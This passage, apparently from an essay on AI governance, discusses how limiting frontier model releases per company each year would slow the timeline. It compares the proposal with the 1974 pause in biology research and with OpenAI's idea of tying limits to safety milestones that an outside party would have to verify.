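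A limit would change the timeline a lot if it held. If each company released one leading model a year instead of three, the first verifier's report in the fastest version of the timeline would come after two new models instead of seven. The biologists who paused their work in 1974 had a set date for a meeting to agree on rules. OpenAI would instead tie each limit to a safety milestone. That suits slow rulemaking better, but someone outside the company would have to decide whether the company had reached it.
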